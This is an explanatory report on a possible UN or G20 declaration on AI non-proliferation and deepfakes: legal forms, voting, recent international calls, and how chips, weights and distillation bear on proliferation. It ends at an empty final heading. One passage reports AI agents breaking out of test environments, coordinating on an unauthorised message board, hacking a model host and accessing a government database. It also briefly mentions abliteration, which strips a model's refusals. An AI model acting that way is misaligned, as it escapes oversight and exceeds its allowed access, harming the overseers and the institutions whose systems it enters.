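# A UN or G20 declaration on AI non-proliferation and deepfakes: possible contents, verification and precedents

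## Declarations, treaties and the AI terms they would use

In a declaration on AI non-proliferation and deepfakes, governments would promise to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, to follow common rules on deceptive media made with AI, or both. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, or the G20, a forum of large economies, could adopt it. The word non-proliferation comes from arms control, where it means keeping nuclear weapons, and the material for building them, from reaching more countries. A deepfake is, roughly, a fabricated picture, recording or video that passes for a real one. How much the declaration could achieve depends partly on the legal form governments choose, and the forms are easy to confuse because their names overlap.

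A treaty is legally binding. Under the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and the text must be in writing. Negotiators settle the wording and adopt it, governments usually sign it, and each state then consents separately to be bound, most often by ratification. A state that took no part can accede later, but it has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, already has an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which it adopted in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. States that join it must report periodically on the measures they have taken (Radu, *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, 2024).

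The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as a generally non-binding statement of principles that may carry political or moral force, and that states neither sign nor ratify. However, whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its title, and the United Nations treaty guide acknowledges that this intent is often hard to establish. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China is a treaty, for example, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not. The AI declarations under discussion are, like most declarations, non-binding.

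| Text | Who adopts it | How | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | UN member states | Consensus, or a majority vote | Recommendation to states |
| Declaration adopted by resolution | UN member states | Consensus, or a majority vote | Recommendation, though its rules may later become customary law |
| G20 leaders' declaration | Leaders of the G20 members | Consensus | Political promise |
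| Treaty | The negotiating states; each then consents for itself | Adoption of the text, then usually signature and ratification | Binding on the states that consent |

### How the General Assembly adopts a text

The General Assembly usually acts by resolution. A declaration is a resolution, or an annex to one, that sets out general principles with some solemnity. In 1963 the Assembly issued its legal principles for outer space as a declaration, resolution 1962 (XVIII). In 2024 it annexed the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, to a resolution called the Pact for the Future.

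Calling a UN General Assembly resolution a "declaration" gives it no additional legal force. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly "may make recommendations" to states on any matter within the Charter's scope. Article 11 expressly includes the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments, which are probably the closest fit for an AI non-proliferation text. Only the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, can pass resolutions that bind member states.

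A member state, called the sponsor, writes the draft, recruits co-sponsors and submits the text under an item already on the General Assembly's agenda. UN staff translate it into the six official languages, and delegations normally have at least a day with it before the Assembly acts. In the full Assembly, most of the bargaining takes place before the sponsor submits the draft.

Roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Consensus means only that no state asks for a vote. A government may dislike several paragraphs, let the text through and put its reservations on record. Because a single request for a vote breaks consensus, delegations can threaten to object in order to win concessions, as the United Nations guide *Action Phase* describes. But the sponsors can respond by calling a vote, winning it and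 dropping the concessions they had offered. A state that opposes an AI declaration can therefore weaken it, or vote against it alone, but cannot block it if enough others want it.

When the Assembly does vote, each state has one vote. Recommendations on international peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and most other matters need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes. If all 193 members voted yes or no, a two-thirds majority would be 129 votes and a simple majority 97. With 40 abstentions, these fall to 102 and 77. A text on dangerous AI capabilities would probably count as a security matter, but sponsors could present one on deepfakes as a question of human rights or culture, which would need only a simple majority.

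The United Nations guide to decisions points out that states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out. If the resolution is only a recommendation, nothing obliges them to. This matters more for non-proliferation than for most subjects, because a hundred countries that build no advanced AI could outvote the few that do, and the resolution would restrain almost nobody.

The Assembly has firmer powers over its own organisation. It approves the UN budget and may create subsidiary bodies. In August 2025 it decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, count these as a step beyond purely declaratory statements. A declaration could also come with a panel to study the problem or a body to collect reports. But before the Assembly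 votes on anything that costs money, the Secretary-General must estimate the expense and the budget committee must consider it. Alden and Chan warn of a "hollowness risk", that new bodies will have too few resources to change much.

### How the G20 adopts a text

The G20 consists of 19 states, the European Union and the African Union. According to Radu, it accounts for two-thirds of the world's population and 85% of global output. It has no founding treaty to define what it may decide and no permanent secretariat to follow up its promises from one year to the next. It also has no power to compel its members, so a member that ignores a leaders' declaration faces embarrassment at worst.

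Officials known as sherpas negotiate the declaration in the months before the annual summit, and the leaders endorse it there. The G20 works by consensus and has no voting rule to fall back on. Every delegation has the equivalent of a veto in a body that does not vote, according to the United Nations guide. A quarrel on one subject can also hold up agreement on the rest. On 4 December 2026, ten days before the Miami summit, *Заключить контакт* (Базанов and Костина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that members were still divided over the declaration's language on trade. The United States wanted to update the rules of world trade, and other members resisted. That kind of dispute can hold up a paragraph on AI, as can objections to the paragraph's own wording.

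The G20 chair passes to a different member each year and has more influence than its formal equality with the other members implies, because it calls the meetings, picks the priorities and steers the drafting. When Brazil held the chair in 2024, it prioritised AI for sustainable development and reducing inequality. The United States holds it in 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), the preview volume for the summit of 14 and 15 December, lists innovation through technology as one of its three headline themes and includes support for "super intelligence" under it. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was hollowing out the G20 agenda, and Brozus (2026), in *Finale in Miami*, calls the American presidency disruptive. A chair can keep a subject in the background for a year, but it needs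 the other members' support to advance one.

Alden and Chan still argue for using the G20. They credit it with advancing financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and adding momentum to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The G20 also brings the G7 countries, the BRICS economies and several middle powers together in a group small enough to bargain. It is not the only platform where competing blocs meet, as Alden and Chan claim, since the same governments sit in the UN General Assembly. But its members include both developers of AI and large markets for it, so a promise they kept would have effects well beyond the group.

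### What a non-binding text can do

International lawyers call such texts soft law because they contain rules or principles but create no legal obligation. Soft law dominates the field. Radu sorted 28 AI governance initiatives in mid-2024 and classed two as binding, the Council of Europe convention and the European Union's AI Act. The other 26 ranged from statements of principle to expert bodies and published indexes. Companies and civil society groups take part in many such efforts, but Natorski argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments keep the deciding role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out soft-law commitments.

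A declaration's most immediate use is as a common reference. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles on matters such as transparency and accountability. The G20, whose members include China and Russia, committed itself to them the same year and reaffirmed its AI principles at New Delhi in 2023. Later negotiators could start from agreed wording instead of debating it again, and critics could judge a government against words it had accepted. Governments do not always act on such commitments. In 2021, 193 states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, but by Radu's account in 2024, fewer than a quarter had put its policy tools into practice.

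A declaration can also prepare a treaty. The Institute of International Law (1987), a learned society of jurists, classed resolutions that set out rules for a future treaty as "law-developing". Governments can test wording at low risk, and states that want binding rules learn which other states would join them.

A declaration could also gain legal force more slowly, through custom. Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind states that never signed anything. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its drafters did not intend to be binding, but whose provisions may have reflected custom or become custom later. Lawyers disagree about how much a resolution contributes. At the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, one speaker complained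 that a draft text treated General Assembly resolutions as mere evidence of custom, although the International Court of Justice had treated the Assembly's declaration on friendly relations between states as customary law in itself. Even if the speaker was right, states have hardly any settled practice on AI for a new declaration to build on.

Finally, national lawmakers borrow from such texts. Radu notes that a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the 2024 guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, both serve as references for national legislation on AI. This may be the most promising way for a declaration to influence deepfake regulation, because national police, courts and regulators would do much of the enforcement. If several parliaments copied one definition, a video platform would face the same rule in all those countries, but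 parliaments could copy a poor definition just as easily.

### The AI terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but by 2026 it no longer was, because newer models were more capable. A declaration that named particular models would become outdated just as quickly.

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, so they fit on a portable drive.

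An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and people around the world copied and modified them within days. A developer can stop offering a model through its own website but cannot recall copies others have stored.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit for counting it in training is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. Two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the weights afterwards. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

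6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A single chip performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 3,000 years to train the model, and 16,000 such chips would need about ten weeks. Running the finished model takes far less hardware, since a compressed version fits on a single server with eight chips. This gap between the hardware needed to train a model and to run a copy comes up repeatedly in proposals to slow the spread of AI.

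*Synthetic media* are images, sound or video made or altered with AI, whether or not they deceive. They include deepfakes, such as the imitation of President Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters in January 2024 not to vote in a primary election, and material that is not a deepfake, such as an AI-drawn dragon on a book cover.

Governments tend to raise dangerous capabilities and deceptive media together because both come from the same technology and easily cross borders. Natorski recounts that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together as areas of risk from general-purpose AI. Developers also lose much of their control over both kinds of misuse once they release a model's weights. But the two problems are quite different. The worry with biological weapons is that AI could help even one more group build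 one. A single failure could be catastrophic, so the natural remedy is to restrict access to weights and chips. Deepfake tools are already widespread and have many harmless uses. The damage comes from particular acts, such as faking a speech or making a sexual image of a real person, and the remedies are mainly rules on use, labels and help for victims.

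## What states have proposed and agreed so far, and who objects

Governments have mostly handled AI non-proliferation and deepfakes separately. As of 5 December 2026, no publicly known declaration, treaty or formal government proposal covers both. The closest is a speech by the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. He called for a global compact on AI based on human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. This addresses both deceptive media and dangerous users, but banning certain uses of AI would not by itself stop a capability from spreading to new holders.

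A few older texts mention both AI non-proliferation and deepfakes but contain few commitments on either. One is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a British summit in November 2023. A month earlier, China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it opposed using AI to spread disinformation and urged joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also opposed technological monopolies and barriers to other countries' AI development, so the text is hard to read as a non-proliferation plan.

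The UN General Assembly has adopted wording on deepfakes and on AI proliferation in separate resolutions. In March 2024 it passed an American draft on civilian AI without a vote. That resolution encourages watermarks, labels and other tools that help people tell authentic content from content made or altered by AI. Later that year the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and six states abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the risks listed in the draft included an arms race and "proliferation to non-State actors".

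That is probably the nearest the Assembly has come to AI non-proliferation, but the phrase appears among the reasons for the resolution, so the states that voted for it made no commitment on proliferation. They encouraged one another to study the subject from several angles. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a narrower text on the risks of building AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The Assembly also tends to keep the subjects apart because it sends disarmament, development and human rights to three different committees.

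### Summit declarations from 2023 to early 2026

The G20 has regularly agreed on AI wording, most of it undemanding. At New Delhi in 2023, the leaders promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would also take account of risks. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades members on such promises, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and then averages the results. Under that method, a government could earn full marks on a pledge this loose by writing a national AI strategy it had already planned. A high score would be evidence that members had been active, but not that any of them had refrained from something they wanted to do.

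In February 2025 France hosted a separate AI summit in Paris, where about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit that November and objected to any leaders' declaration in its absence. The other members adopted one anyway on the first day, though Argentina refused to endorse it. Consensus gives each G20 member a veto, but that veto seems to be weaker when the member doesn't attend. On AI, the leaders' most concrete offer was an "AI for Africa" initiative to expand computing power, skills and good data on the continent. They treated the spread of AI as something to encourage, as most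 developing countries still do.

India hosted the next global AI summit in February 2026, three months after Modi's speech. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It contains voluntary initiatives on matters such as access to AI resources, skills and trustworthy systems. The countries did not jointly commit to Modi's strict prohibitions. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI. The United States was apparently willing to sign a broad text if it created no rules and no institution with power over American companies.

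### The calls of autumn 2026

Campaigners had already asked for much more. In September 2025, over 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that no AI system or user should cross. The organisers' examples included helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and deceiving people into thinking they are dealing with a human. These examples are fairly close to the subject of a declaration on AI non-proliferation and deepfakes, although a chatbot that poses as a person is not quite a deepfake. Governments have not agreed on such limits, and less than four weeks remain before the deadline.

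A series of incidents moved some leaders in 2026, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the main ones. The UN's new scientific panel on AI described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, broke out of their test environments in July. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. That month 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

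On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. It had 22 signatures from 20 countries at its launch, by the count in the Finnish president's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), including that of the president of the European Commission. The signers made three requests:

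1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are tested levels of ability such as giving real help with a weapon.

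The third request is the most ambitious and the only one that points towards something like a non-proliferation body, but its signers agreed only to "explore" the idea. In the first request, they called for mandatory testing without naming who would make it mandatory. They did not mention deepfakes or ask anyone to keep models or weights from spreading, and they insisted that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

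By the next day, the list of signatories had grown to 21 countries and the Commission, but the biggest AI powers had not signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as non-signers.

France then gathered its own coalition. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting, largely by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Both governments and companies signed it, whereas companies could not join a UN resolution or a G20 declaration. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyber-attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of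 their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

One clause in the Paris Call directly addresses the spread of capabilities. In it, developers "acknowledge" the risk that others will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They add that the benefits of open-weight development need to be preserved. The clause describes the central problem of AI non-proliferation quite accurately but commits nobody to a solution. The call does not mention deepfakes, although two of the companies that signed it, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, make tools for generating video and images.

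The Paris call's text and list of signers both changed in the first day or so. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian copy refers to urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to those areas, but the commitments later in the text still include no inspections or other means for one signer to check on another.

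*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint that the Paris Call is too weak from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that helped organise the red lines campaign. The complaint seems fair. The Call sets no shared risk limits, so one signer could release a model after a test result that would lead another to hold it back. Outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a developer plenty of room to decline.

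| Government | Call for Control, list of 21 September | Paris Call, list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| China | No | No |
| Russia | No | No |
| India | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes |

The two countries that build most frontier models signed neither text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign the Paris Call, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so American involvement was slightly greater than the missing government signature suggests. Google and Meta did not sign. A company can also withdraw whenever its management chooses, and its signature gives other governments no claim against the US government.

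### The American objection

The Trump administration objects mainly to new institutions. On 1 September 2026, as G20 technology officials began a two-day meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies for governing AI. Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the meeting. The heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk attended by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation against public trust and safety.

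Stan finds the American approach effective because it is procedural. Washington only had to argue against creating a body that could write rules, without defending a rival set of its own. Stan adds that governments cite G20 wording when they act at home, so a sentence supporting international oversight would be awkward for an administration that opposes it.

The United States took the same position at the UN. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. On 23 September, the Security Council held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI, its first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France, which chaired the Council that month, used a non-proliferation argument to justify bringing the subject before the Council. It said AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge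 with both peaceful and harmful applications, easier to acquire in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Kratsios answered that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

The American position matters most in the Security Council, where the United States, like China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, can veto a resolution. For the Council to adopt binding AI controls, the United States would have to change its position or at least abstain.

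The United States has respectable reasons for its view. A new international body could be slow, give rivals a say over American companies, and freeze technical standards that need to change every few months. But the administration has not refused all cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy in September as moving on three levels: a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, coalitions of like-minded states, and the UN's own processes. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent for such a deal in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A short text that two governments can carry out themselves is easier for Washington to accept than a new organisation, but it excludes all other countries.

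### China, Russia and the vote of November 2026

China is much more supportive of the UN than the United States is. At the September briefing, its ambassador took the opposite position to the American one, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In its 2023 initiative, China backed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2024 it sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

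This evidence does not show that China supports non-proliferation. China objects to unilateral measures that cut countries off from AI technology, a position evidently aimed at American export controls on advanced chips. It wants an institution that gives developing countries a voice and expands access to AI. An agreement to restrict chips or model weights would have to overcome that objection, even if Chinese officials endorsed the body that ran it.

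In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance. The draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. It also addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes the purpose of those two bodies as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides.

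Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, defended the draft by arguing that AI is a technology for everyone, that no chosen group of states or companies should monopolise it, and that developing countries need wider access, according to Алешин (2026), *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti. He said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from dictation by certain countries and corporations. On that view, a non-proliferation declaration would look like a way to formalise the monopoly.

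The committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), from the Russian online newspaper *Век*, gives 42 abstentions. The higher figure is more likely because it would mean that 183 states took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms that EconoTimes reports from the same session.

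The opponents gave quite different reasons:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
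- The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against. Some doubts came from outside the rich countries. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue, which is an example of the "hollowness risk" that Alden and Chan describe.

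The vote is weak evidence of a split over AI in particular. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of its 13 drafts in that session, and the United States was one of only three states to vote against the text on dust storms. The 57 states resisted a Russian text about who should direct the UN's work. That doesn't make them opponents of AI governance, since Canada, Norway and Japan were among them and had all signed the Paris Call two weeks earlier.

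Judging by this vote, a restrictive text would be hard to get through the Assembly without broad support. Russia's draft won 58% of the yes and no votes, enough for a simple majority. If the Assembly had treated it as a question of peace and security, Russia would have needed a two-thirds majority, or 91 of the 136 votes. That is 12 more than it got, even though the draft offered developing countries access. The sponsors of a non-proliferation declaration would be asking many of the same countries to accept limits, with fewer benefits in return.

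### Miami and the year after

As of 5 December, the Miami summit has not taken place, so there is no leaders' declaration. Given the American position, a call for a new AI institution would be surprising. A sentence on voluntary cooperation seems more likely. A line on fraud or sexual deepfakes would not require a new body either, but neither statement would be a non-proliferation commitment.

The United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. After the Paris meeting, the British government still wanted to take international AI standards to the 2027 G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Having hosted the Bletchley summit gives Britain some standing to do this, but it would need American consent.

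On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a similar timetable, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot compel them to do so, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

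## What non-proliferation means for AI, and whether the case for it holds

Governments have used the word "proliferation" in texts on AI without deciding what must not spread, or to whom. In arms control, the word gets most of its meaning from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and people who want non-proliferation for AI usually have that treaty in mind.

### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

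The NPT sorts its members into two classes. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy on the website of the UN's disarmament office, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Four articles contain the core of the bargain:

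- In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help states without them to make or acquire them.
- In Article II, the other members promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire such weapons.
- In Article IV, all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment and knowledge for it.
- In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

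Most states thus agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise that the five would work towards giving up theirs. The bargain is practical because states can control fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material, and no member may supply them with nuclear material that is not subject to inspection.

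An AI agreement of this kind would lack a big advantage, because AI has no sharp line between civilian and military work. Nuclear technology has a fairly sharp one, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out. A power station can run on imported fuel without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. By contrast, an AI model that helps to design a vaccine contains much of the knowledge needed to alter a virus, and the same chips can run it for either purpose.

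### What would take the place of fissile material

Chips are the most popular candidate for control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" building on existing export controls. Chips are physical objects, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. But physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability has no comparable minimum and keeps falling as methods improve.

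Model weights are closer to a finished weapon than to its raw material, because whoever obtains them can skip the training. They are also much easier to steal than uranium, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice.

Training methods and data would be harder still to control. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Meta used about 38,000 times that total to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Still, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group trying to advance the state of the art would eventually need more chips and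 become easier to detect.

That leaves the finished ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Governments fear the ability itself, and a rule about it would cover every route by which a new holder might acquire it. But testers can measure an ability only once a developer has trained a model that has it. It probably makes most sense to define the danger by ability and then act on weights and chips, which governments and companies can guard or count.

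### How non-proliferation differs from related policies

Non-proliferation limits who holds a capability. The existing holders may keep and improve it unless they promise otherwise, as the nuclear powers did in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A single government can use export controls for non-proliferation or simply to stay ahead of a rival. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the interviewer Wiblin that there had been very little agreement about the goal of America's chip controls. The goal matters because controls that keep Chinese companies from building the largest data centres could succeed as competition policy while doing nothing about a terrorist group with a few dozen chips.

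A halt goes further than non-proliferation because it also stops those in the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, including in the United States and China, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38 times the upper limit. The draft includes export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, but mainly to stop non-members from carrying on while members hold back.

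| Policy | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Who holds a dangerous capability | The NPT |
| Export control | What may leave a country, and who may receive it | American controls on AI chips |
| Ban on certain uses | What anybody may do with AI | Modi's call to prohibit the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism |
| Halt to development | Whether anybody may build more capable models | The draft by Scher and colleagues |

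### Six hard cases

The clearest case of proliferation is an open-weight release of a model with a dangerous ability. The developer cannot recall the copies, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, looks for other points at which export controls could still work. There is no reason to stop the spread of open-weight models without dangerous abilities, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a public good in *Our position on open-weights models*.

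Paid access over the internet is harder to classify, because the weights stay on the company's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law, which normally governs transfers of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is still unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

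A more useful test for non-proliferation is whether the provider can still refuse requests or close the customer's account. A customer who rents access has the capability only while the provider allows it. But the provider cannot take back answers, so if the model has already explained how to make a pathogen more contagious, that knowledge has spread.

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which lets it keep some of the stronger model's abilities even if it later loses access. No weights cross a border, and each question may look like ordinary use. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he sees as a way for rivals to build stronger models with fewer chips. Distillation should count as proliferation when the new model acquires a dangerous ability. Banning all training on another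 model's outputs would be too broad, because it would also stop a university from building a small tutoring program that way.

The nuclear treaty's wording would leave a gap if applied to stolen AI weights. A state that received stolen nuclear weapons would violate Article II, but Article I prohibits only deliberate transfers and assistance, so similar wording for AI would not cover a company that guarded its weights badly. A duty to protect weights may therefore be more valuable than a promise not to hand them over. Hendrycks and colleagues make such protection a central part of their plan, though they acknowledge limits to how well a company can defend itself against a superpower.

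A rule copied from the NPT would forbid transfers even to allies, because Article I bars them "to any recipient whatsoever". The US has been more flexible with AI. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Exceptions for trusted recipients make sense if the aim is to keep a capability from terrorists, but not if it is to limit how many governments have it.

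A published paper usually spreads a method, which readers still have to turn into a working model. The American experience with encryption suggests that governments should be wary of restricting publication. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, recounts how the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A general ban on AI papers would probably fare no better, although there is a stronger case for withholding detailed instructions for a specific weapon.

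### The case for non-proliferation

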